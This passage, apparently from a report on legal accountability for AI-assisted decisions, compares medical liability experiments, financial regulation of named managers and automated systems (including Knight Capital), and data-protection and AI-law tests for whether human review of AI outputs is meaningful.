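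- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, reported test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

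To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the software, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also alert the doctor to missing patient information. Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything and because automation bias gets worse under time pressure. For example, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history and blood tests might escape regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours would not.

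Software that gives a single answer strictly fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the 6 January update already allowed more products onto the market without the agency reviewing them first.

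The last criterion resembles the tracing condition for meaningful human control, because both depend on whether a person can understand what the software did. But the criterion concerns what the maker intends doctors to be able to do, and nobody has to show that they do it. A program may therefore avoid the FDA's scrutiny because doctors can check it, and then be used in a hospital where they have no time to. The guidance could affect a negligence trial, although it doesn't determine who is negligent. If the software showed the doctor that it had no record of the patient's kidney function, she would struggle to explain why she followed its advice.

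### How mock jurors judge doctors

Because there are few real verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) claims to report the first such experiment on medical AI. In March 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and gave each one a version of the ovarian cancer case. The AI recommended either the usual dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers excluded about a third of participants, nearly all for failing comprehension questions, which left 1,356.

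Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors stood in for the experts whom German courts appoint. These are the average ratings in both experiments, where a higher number means a more reasonable decision. (The later paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

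| The AI's advice and the doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised the usual dose; doctor gave it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| AI advised the unusual dose; doctor gave it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| AI advised the unusual dose; doctor gave the usual one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| AI advised the usual dose; doctor gave the unusual one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

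The Americans did not punish doctors for following unusual advice, although Price and his co-authors had feared they would. In 2020 they rated the doctor who accepted unusual advice slightly higher than the one who rejected it and gave the usual dose. By 2023 the two ratings were statistically equivalent. The doctors who accepted the AI's advice had followed bad advice, while those who rejected it had overridden good advice, so American jurors were more forgiving of the first mistake.

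The table also shows how much the AI's agreement raised a doctor's score. In the 2020 experiment, doctors whose AI agreed with them scored 1.22 points higher than those whose AI disagreed, for both the usual and the unusual dose. In 2023 the difference was only 0.42 points for either dose. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, but these results suggest that it shrank. The comparison is rough because the second experiment worded its question a little differently.

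The German doctors were the most lenient, and they rated the two doses about equally when the doctor gave the one the AI had recommended. This might worry a patient in Germany, where a court-appointed doctor's opinion can decide the case.

Radiologists face a different problem, because an AI may have flagged the abnormality they missed. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), they gave more than 1,300 people cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In another, the radiologist missed a lung cancer that killed the patient.

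Bettelheim reports that when the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Bernstein thinks a radiologist who misses what an AI caught could be worse off than one who had no AI.

Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist after the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong. This is a sensible reaction. Suppose 10 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, and an AI flags nine of them and 50 healthy scans. A radiologist who dismisses a flag will be right about 85% of the time. At trial, the jury hears about only one scan and already knows that it showed a bleed.

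### Reading the scan first

The same team then tested whether a different routine would protect the radiologist. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, they gave 282 people another version of the brain-bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient received t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and can make bleeding worse. Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had first looked at it without the AI, then again with it.

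In the single-reading group, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-reading group. *Nature Health* published the study on 10 March 2026.

The result is awkward for the view that accountability should follow contribution. The radiologist who first read the scan alone reached an independent conclusion and kept to it, so the missed bleed was more clearly that radiologist's own judgement. Yet the participants blamed this radiologist less. They seem to have cared more about how carefully the radiologist had checked.

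The experiment can't show which part of the routine caused the difference, because the radiologist in the second group both read the scan before seeing the AI's result and read it twice. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a double reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality too. The participants answered questions individually about a short written case, without hearing expert witnesses or having to persuade eleven other jurors.

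Reading every scan twice also takes time. For a radiologist without that time, an easier way to avoid a lawsuit is to agree with the AI or order another test. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, study co-author Grayson Baird warns that the penalty for disagreeing with an AI is already too high. Patients suffer anxiety and undergo unnecessary follow-up scans as a result. If doctors defer to the AI because they fear a lawsuit, that defeats the purpose of having them check its work.

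### Tools that doctors did not choose

Many doctors expect to take the blame for an AI's mistakes. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. One doctor interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Medicine* said that if a psychiatrist trusted a machine and the patient died by suicide, the psychiatrist would still be at fault. Researchers at Johns Hopkins have found that people consistently see doctors as more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulator. They argue that too much responsibility shifts to doctors because people think doctors control the technology.

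In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the country, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors who use an AI product as intended when it injures a patient. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors if they require doctors to use a particular product. Bettelheim describes one of the AMA's examples, in which an AI recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check what information it used.

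In principle, negligence law already protects that doctor, because a competent colleague could not have found the error either. But she would still have to establish this in a lawsuit, and the experiments suggest that jurors might hold the AI's output against her whatever she did.

The reply to the doctors is that a patient needs one identifiable person who answers for her care. She has met her doctor, but she probably doesn't know which company made the software, who at the hospital set the sensitivity of its alarms, or what the contract between the hospital and the company says. If the doctor could refer her to the hospital, and the hospital to the vendor, she might end up with a licence like HeartWise's and nobody to sue. The doctor is also usually the last person who can stop a bad recommendation from reaching her. To address this, the AMA would require AI companies to carry adequate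 liability insurance, so that an injured patient could still claim from somebody.

Patients need one person to answer to them, which is a good reason to make doctors explain their decisions. It is a weaker reason to make doctors pay for faults they couldn't have found, since a hospital or an insurer can pay just as well.

The AMA's proposal is still too broad. In policies adopted at its annual meeting in June, the AMA insisted that AI should remain an assistive tool under doctors' oversight. Doctors who claim that authority can't also be free of liability whenever they use a product as intended. A doctor can follow every instruction in the manual and still accept a recommendation that any competent colleague would have questioned. A narrower law could protect doctors from liability only for faults that a competent colleague with the same information and time would have missed. Hospitals would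 then be accountable for how much time doctors have, because they decide how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift.

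## Financial firms and named managers answer for their systems

Financial regulators already treat banks and brokers much as the American Medical Association would like the law to treat hospitals. If a bank's AI wrongly turns down a thousand borrowers, the bank is responsible, whether it built the system or bought it. The regulator doesn't have to determine how much a loan officer contributed to each refusal. In Britain, the regulator can also pursue a senior manager, because the bank must tell it in advance who runs that part of the business.

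### Britain's named managers

Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when investigators had struggled to hold individuals responsible for failures. The regime has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Two regulators enforce it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Senior managers need a regulator's approval, and the firm must submit a statement of responsibilities listing what each one is in charge of. If something later goes wrong, investigators can start from that statement.

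If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can discipline the manager for not taking the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped that requirement before it took effect. Because the regulator has to prove that the manager did not take them, a bank manager is in a stronger legal position than the shopkeeper under the Food Safety Act.

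Firms don't have to put a manager in charge of AI specifically, and the regulators told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that such a role was unnecessary, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Responsibility will often fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs the technology, and the chief risk officer. But Addleshaw Goddard doubts that the manager in charge of insurance claims, for example, could avoid responsibility by blaming those two officers if an AI mishandled the claims. Several managers may have to answer for the same failure, each for the precautions they took.

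Some in the industry object that holding managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand is too burdensome. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand those systems.

### What counts as a reasonable step

Addleshaw Goddard infers from past cases about computer systems that managers should think carefully about what an AI tool is for, what it depends on, how their firm tests and approves it, and how well it works in practice. Addleshaw Goddard then describes a case in which a manager does all this and customers still suffer.

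In the example, the tool tested well, but advisers warned that it would sometimes behave unexpectedly because of unavoidable limits in the technology. The manager approved it with imperfect safeguards. The average wait for a decision fell from a month to two days. Customers got the same result as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool failed badly and caused serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable under the present rules.

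The answer should depend partly on whether the manager could have found the 5%. If the failures were concentrated among customers with unusual medical histories, checking a modest sample of decisions would have revealed the pattern, and the manager would find it hard to defend leaving the tool running. If the failures were random, sampling would show how often the tool failed but not which customers to protect. The manager could then do little except give people a quick way to get a human decision or switch the tool off.

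In January 2026 the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on "the level of assurance expected from senior managers" when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. The FCA had told the committee in 2025 that it did not plan to introduce prescriptive AI rules, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services turning principles into practice*. It then commissioned the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. Brusnahan reports in *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach* that the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, used the review to ask for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight". The review left the regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

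On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in governance and accountability, the treatment of customers, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). A month later David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects.

Neither regulator has publicly disciplined a senior manager over an AI failure. That may change. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms.

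The nearest precedent concerns an ordinary computer system. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, and many customers could not get at their money. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. A supplier had assured the bank that it was ready to run the platform, and the PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB got enough evidence that the supplier was ready. A manager who relies on an AI vendor's assurances might face the same criticism. But Abarca could have demanded test results from the supplier's data centres, whereas a manager in the 95% example already had good ones.

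The regime's main advantage over a test based on contribution is that it avoids dividing one decision among several people. But its threshold, "reasonable steps", is about as vague as the U.S. Copyright Office's "sufficient expressive elements". The Copyright Office has applied its test to thousands of works made with AI, so an artist can look up which kinds of editing have succeeded, but a bank manager can consult only the Abarca case and a few others, none about AI.

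### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

American rules for stockbrokers are more specific about some of the controls a firm must have. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, requires each firm to maintain a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law. The firm must assign a qualified supervisor to each type of business, but the firm keeps final responsibility. FINRA confirmed in 2024 that the rule applies when firms use generative AI.

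The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) market access rule requires brokers that send orders directly to exchanges to have automatic controls. These must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or look like mistakes. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

The SEC first enforced this rule against Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. The New York Stock Exchange was to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight had rewritten part of its order router to take part. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second technician to check. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the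 new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, the system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading started, some customers' orders reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg. The function should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares, but it kept sending orders because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested it.

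Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, but those servers then started running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

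Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading, and Knight relied on people watching a screen to notice the breach. The SEC also faulted the chief executive's certificate for stating only that Knight had processes for achieving compliance, not that its controls complied. The SEC fined Knight $12 million and charged no individual.

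Anyone can miss a server, and an automatic limit would have contained the damage whoever made the mistake. That is a reason not to assign accountability by contribution alone, which would make the technician an obvious target. The case was also fairly easy to judge because the rule specified the missing control, whereas no rule specifies the controls that would have caught the 5% of bad decisions in the insurance example.

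The fine was under 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls. But a bank whose AI wrongly refuses loans may lose very little, because the harm falls mostly on the applicants. Fines then have to provide most of the deterrence, unless applicants can sue, as enterprise liability would allow in some cases.

### People who are able to question a model

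American bank regulators have relied on guidance about "model risk", the danger that a wrong or misused model will lead to bad decisions. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the best-known version, SR 11-7, in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that SR 11-7 no longer applies.

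The replacement keeps the main ideas. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, an effective inventory holds enough information for a bank to understand the risks of its models, individually and together. Validation tests whether each model works as expected, usually before the bank first uses it. For example, if a model predicts which mortgages will default, validators would ask whether data from years of low interest rates can support predictions for years of high rates. They would also compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and keep checking as the bank's customers change.

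Banks should also subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. Many reviewers of AI-assisted decisions lack that standing. The housing officer whose screen offers only "approve" and "refuse", for example, might spot a flaw in the AI's recommendations within a week but could not make anyone fix it.

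The Federal Reserve considers it sound practice for a bank to learn how a model it buys works and to monitor the results, even though vendors often withhold their code and data. HeartWise, by contrast, could use its licence to leave medical decisions to the clinic's doctor.

The guidance that replaced SR 11-7 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking. SR 11-7 set no minimum bank size (Management Solutions, 2026), but the agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

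The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because the technology is new and changing fast. The guidance therefore covers a model that calculates a borrower's chance of default but not a chatbot that drafts the loan officer's recommendation. It also excludes software that only follows fixed rules, so it probably would not have covered Knight's router.

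In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for assessing banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence" following a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) judges risk by what a system can do and who oversees it, not by how sophisticated it is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The system behind Knight's losses fits the first description well.

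According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also distinguishes two kinds of human control. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. A "human on the loop" monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". Banks may name accountable executives for their systems, but the framework does not require this or set any other enforceable standard.

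The OCC discloses in a footnote that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that "a human", whom the footnote does not name, reviewed, edited and approved the content.

### Reasons for a refused borrower

A refused borrower in the United States has a firmer right, because it comes from a statute. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or say that they can ask for them. Regulation B rules out answers such as "you did not reach our qualifying score" or "our internal policy", because the applicant can't learn from them what to correct.

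A lender can easily find the reasons for a denial if it uses an old-fashioned scorecard, which adds up points for each fact about the applicant. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant with people who only just qualified. Suppose they averaged 60 points for length of credit history and 50 for income, while the applicant got 20 and 45. The applicant fell 40 points short on credit history and only 5 on income, so the lender should give the short credit history as a reason.

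A complex model may not assign each fact separate points that can be compared. It might treat a short credit history as harmless for a nurse with savings but as serious for a self-employed builder without any. Statistical methods can estimate how much each fact contributed, but two methods may rank the facts differently for the same applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that lenders cannot use the complexity of their models as an excuse. If a lender can't identify the specific reasons for a model's decisions, it shouldn't use the model to make them. In 2023 the Bureau added that lenders cannot just tick the nearest item on its sample form. For instance, a lender that cuts someone's credit because of where they shop would generally need to say more than "purchasing history".

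The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but it can't abolish the duty that way, because Congress put it in the Act. The OCC's November framework likewise treats a bank's legal obligations as unchanged by AI, as Morrison Foerster report. (In Europe, the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores addresses a related problem through data protection law.)

The duty gives the lender a reason to choose a model it can explain. But the applicant can't easily tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones, so someone with access to the model still has to check them.

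### Whose knowledge counts when algorithms trade

A firm can be responsible for its system regardless of what any particular person knew, but some legal rules depend on knowledge. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered when two computer programs made a contract with no human watching.

B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using software written mainly by B2C2 director Maxime Boonen. Boonen had programmed it to offer to sell the cryptocurrency ether at 10 bitcoin each if it could not detect enough other orders to work out a market price. The usual price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

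On 19 April a fault at Quoine cut the exchange's own trading program off from outside prices, and the exchange almost ran out of orders. Its software calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether on their behalf to close their positions. B2C2 had made almost all the remaining offers. The customers paid roughly 250 times the normal price, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

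Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. Under that doctrine, a party can escape a contract if it made a fundamental mistake about the terms and the other side knew. But programs, which cannot know anything, made the trades, and Boonen learned about them only afterwards. The majority therefore looked at the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program up to the trade. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that anyone accepting an offer of 10 bitcoin would be acting under a mistake, and whether he had set the price to exploit that. They found he had not, so Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

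One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he thought it obvious that something had gone badly wrong. His approach is like judging a reviewer by what she should have noticed, whereas the majority traced responsibility to an earlier choice.

The majority's answer worked because the program was deterministic: it always did the same thing with the same inputs. Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself and could explain why. A trading model that learns from data may arrive at a price that none of its programmers chose or foresaw, so asking what they knew about it will often produce no answer. Boonen was also a director of the company that gained from the trades. When a bank buys its model, the programmer may work for a vendor and know nothing about how the bank uses it, and the manager named in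 the statement of responsibilities may never have seen the code.

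## Laws that ask whether human review is real

A careful housing officer and a careless one will both approve an AI's recommendation unchanged when it is right, so neither an authorship test nor a job title can distinguish them. On another view, accountability depends on whether the person could judge the case herself and whether she did.

Whether a human reviewer can exercise her own judgment on an AI-assisted decision depends largely on her employer, which decides her training, her workload and what appears on her screen, but she is responsible for whether she uses that judgment. Data protection law comes closest to a written threshold for real human review. It gives people extra rights when no human really took part in a decision about them, so somebody has to decide whether the reviewer's part was real.

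### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions.

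Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on Dutch case law, Metikoš (2023) explains that European regulators do not accept symbolic human involvement as a way to avoid the article. The human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so paying somebody to press a key is not enough.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) blocked another way around the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for details, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions. Those customers generally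 don't know the weights, so she could not have got them from the lender either.

The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Since a computer produced the score, the decision was solely automated, whatever the bank's staff did afterwards.

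The result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A test based on that finding is harder to evade than a rule about what one employee did. But the finding doesn't show that the banks' staff were careless. If people with very low scores are usually bad risks, a loan officer who studied every file would also refuse nearly all of them.

### Uber's two reviewers

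Four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity, which a specialist team then investigated, and that two members of the team had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention, as the law firm De Clercq recounts in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

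On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the drivers. It found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in Fountain Court Chambers' translation. The review team worked in Kraków and had not spoken to these drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had based a decision on a conversation with a driver. Uber had also left the reviewers' qualifications unclear, according to an account in the AI Incident Database.

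The two courts differed mainly over proof. The district court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the people following it had influenced the outcome.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible to the court, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. An interview is good evidence of human review because a reviewer can learn something from it that isn't in the software's data, although the interviewer may already have decided. The court also rejected the driver's claim that Uber had wrongly withheld information about the automated decision, so this driver ended up with weaker rights than the others despite being treated more fairly.

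The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber almost €825 million in an easier case. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator, CNIL, which passed on complaints from more than 170 drivers, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has stopped the practice but appealed the fine, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

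### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). Firms may now make most solely automated decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

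The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision therefore does not count as entirely automated if an official had that opportunity but never used it. The ordinary test also requires that someone exercised judgment.

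The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on the ordinary test. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
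- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. The firm should also record how the human took part. Designing the system does not count as involvement, since designers finish their work long before anyone applies the system to a particular person. Under the theory of meaningful human control, however, a designer can supply the necessary understanding.

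The ICO also looked at how 30 employers used recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most employers thought the software merely supported their decisions, because managers saw the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains why this was often wrong. In its case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked to reject each one.

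The manager's skill and authority are the same for every candidate, so an employer cannot pass the test just by describing her job. An investigator has to look at individual decisions.

The ICO's draft guidance is more lenient in another example, in which a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness. The ICO considers a manager meaningfully involved if she reviews the data before issuing a warning. The example doesn't include her asking the employee why he was late, which the Amsterdam appeal court might have wanted her to do. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the ICO must produce a statutory code of practice after it finalises the guidance.

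### California's three conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) has put its test for human involvement into binding regulations. These cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

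If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions. Otherwise, from 1 January 2027, a business that uses the technology for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing must notify people and usually let them opt out. Mondaq's *Automated decision making under the microscope* describes a separate role for human review, in which a business can avoid offering some opt-outs by letting people appeal to a human who understands the output and can change the result.

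An earlier draft from the CPPA (2024) also covered technology that "substantially" facilitates human decision-making, for example by producing an output that a person uses as a key factor. The rules would have applied to such a decision even if a competent person had reviewed it. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Rolls Out Preliminary AI Regs* had supported similarly broad wording so that businesses could not use humans "as a loophole". California's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), argued that the agency was exceeding its legal powers and that opt-outs had to be limited to decisions made without human involvement. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025.

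### What Article 14 requires of an AI system

The EU's AI Act places its main duty on the companies that make AI systems. Article 14 requires them to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
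- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

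Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes what overseers must be able to do but doesn't require them to do it in any particular case. A system could meet every requirement even if its overseer approves every output without checking it. The FDA's rule on software that doctors can check has the same weakness.

These duties do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

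### Decisions that only a clinician may make

California goes further for health insurers, which often decide whether a treatment that a doctor has requested is medically necessary. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI must not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the specific clinical issues, may decide that. The clinician must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

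A British employer can let software reject candidates if it provides safeguards, but a Californian insurer must have a clinician consider the case, whatever other safeguards it offers the patient. California's law does not explain how to tell whether the clinician really did so. If a doctor signs an AI-drafted refusal after a few seconds, the insurer's file may look the same as if she had spent half an hour on it.

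### The tests compared by element

The column for Article 22 shows what mattered in Amsterdam, together with the European regulators' guidelines.

| Element | Article 22 | ICO draft guidance | California privacy rules | EU AI Act | California medical necessity law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Trained and qualified to understand the system | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Understands the system's abilities and limits | Licensed, and competent in the specific clinical issues |
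| Information | Facts beyond the software's signal, such as the driver's account | Data and factors behind the decision | Output and other relevant information | Enough to interpret the output correctly | Doctor's recommendation, history and circumstances |
| Time | No minimum | Review before the decision takes effect; no minimum | No minimum | Able to intervene; no minimum | No minimum |
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can change the decision | Can make or change the decision | Can override the output or stop the system | Makes the decision |
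| Independence | Agreement between two colleagues was not enough | Not a listed criterion | Not mentioned | Two separate checks for remote biometric identification | Not mentioned |
| Evidence of disagreement | Court looked for cases that a conversation had decided | Records of involvement, but no set rate | Not required | Not required | Not required |

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, although most of the other elements depend on the reviewer having enough time. An official with forty seconds per case may know how to interpret a score, have the file open and be allowed to reverse the result, but she cannot read the file in that time.

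According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that they could override the AI without being penalised. It also warned that if reviewers routinely agreed with the AI and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions might count as solely automated.

Counting how often reviewers disagree with an AI would be a poor test by itself. Suppose the AI gets 30 of 1,000 cases wrong. A perfect reviewer would override it 30 times. A reviewer who overrode 30 cases at random would have the same count but would probably correct only about one error. As AI systems improve, even excellent reviewers will rarely disagree with them, so the count will become less informative. A regulator would have to check whether the overrides were right and which errors the reviewer missed.

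### What it means to pass

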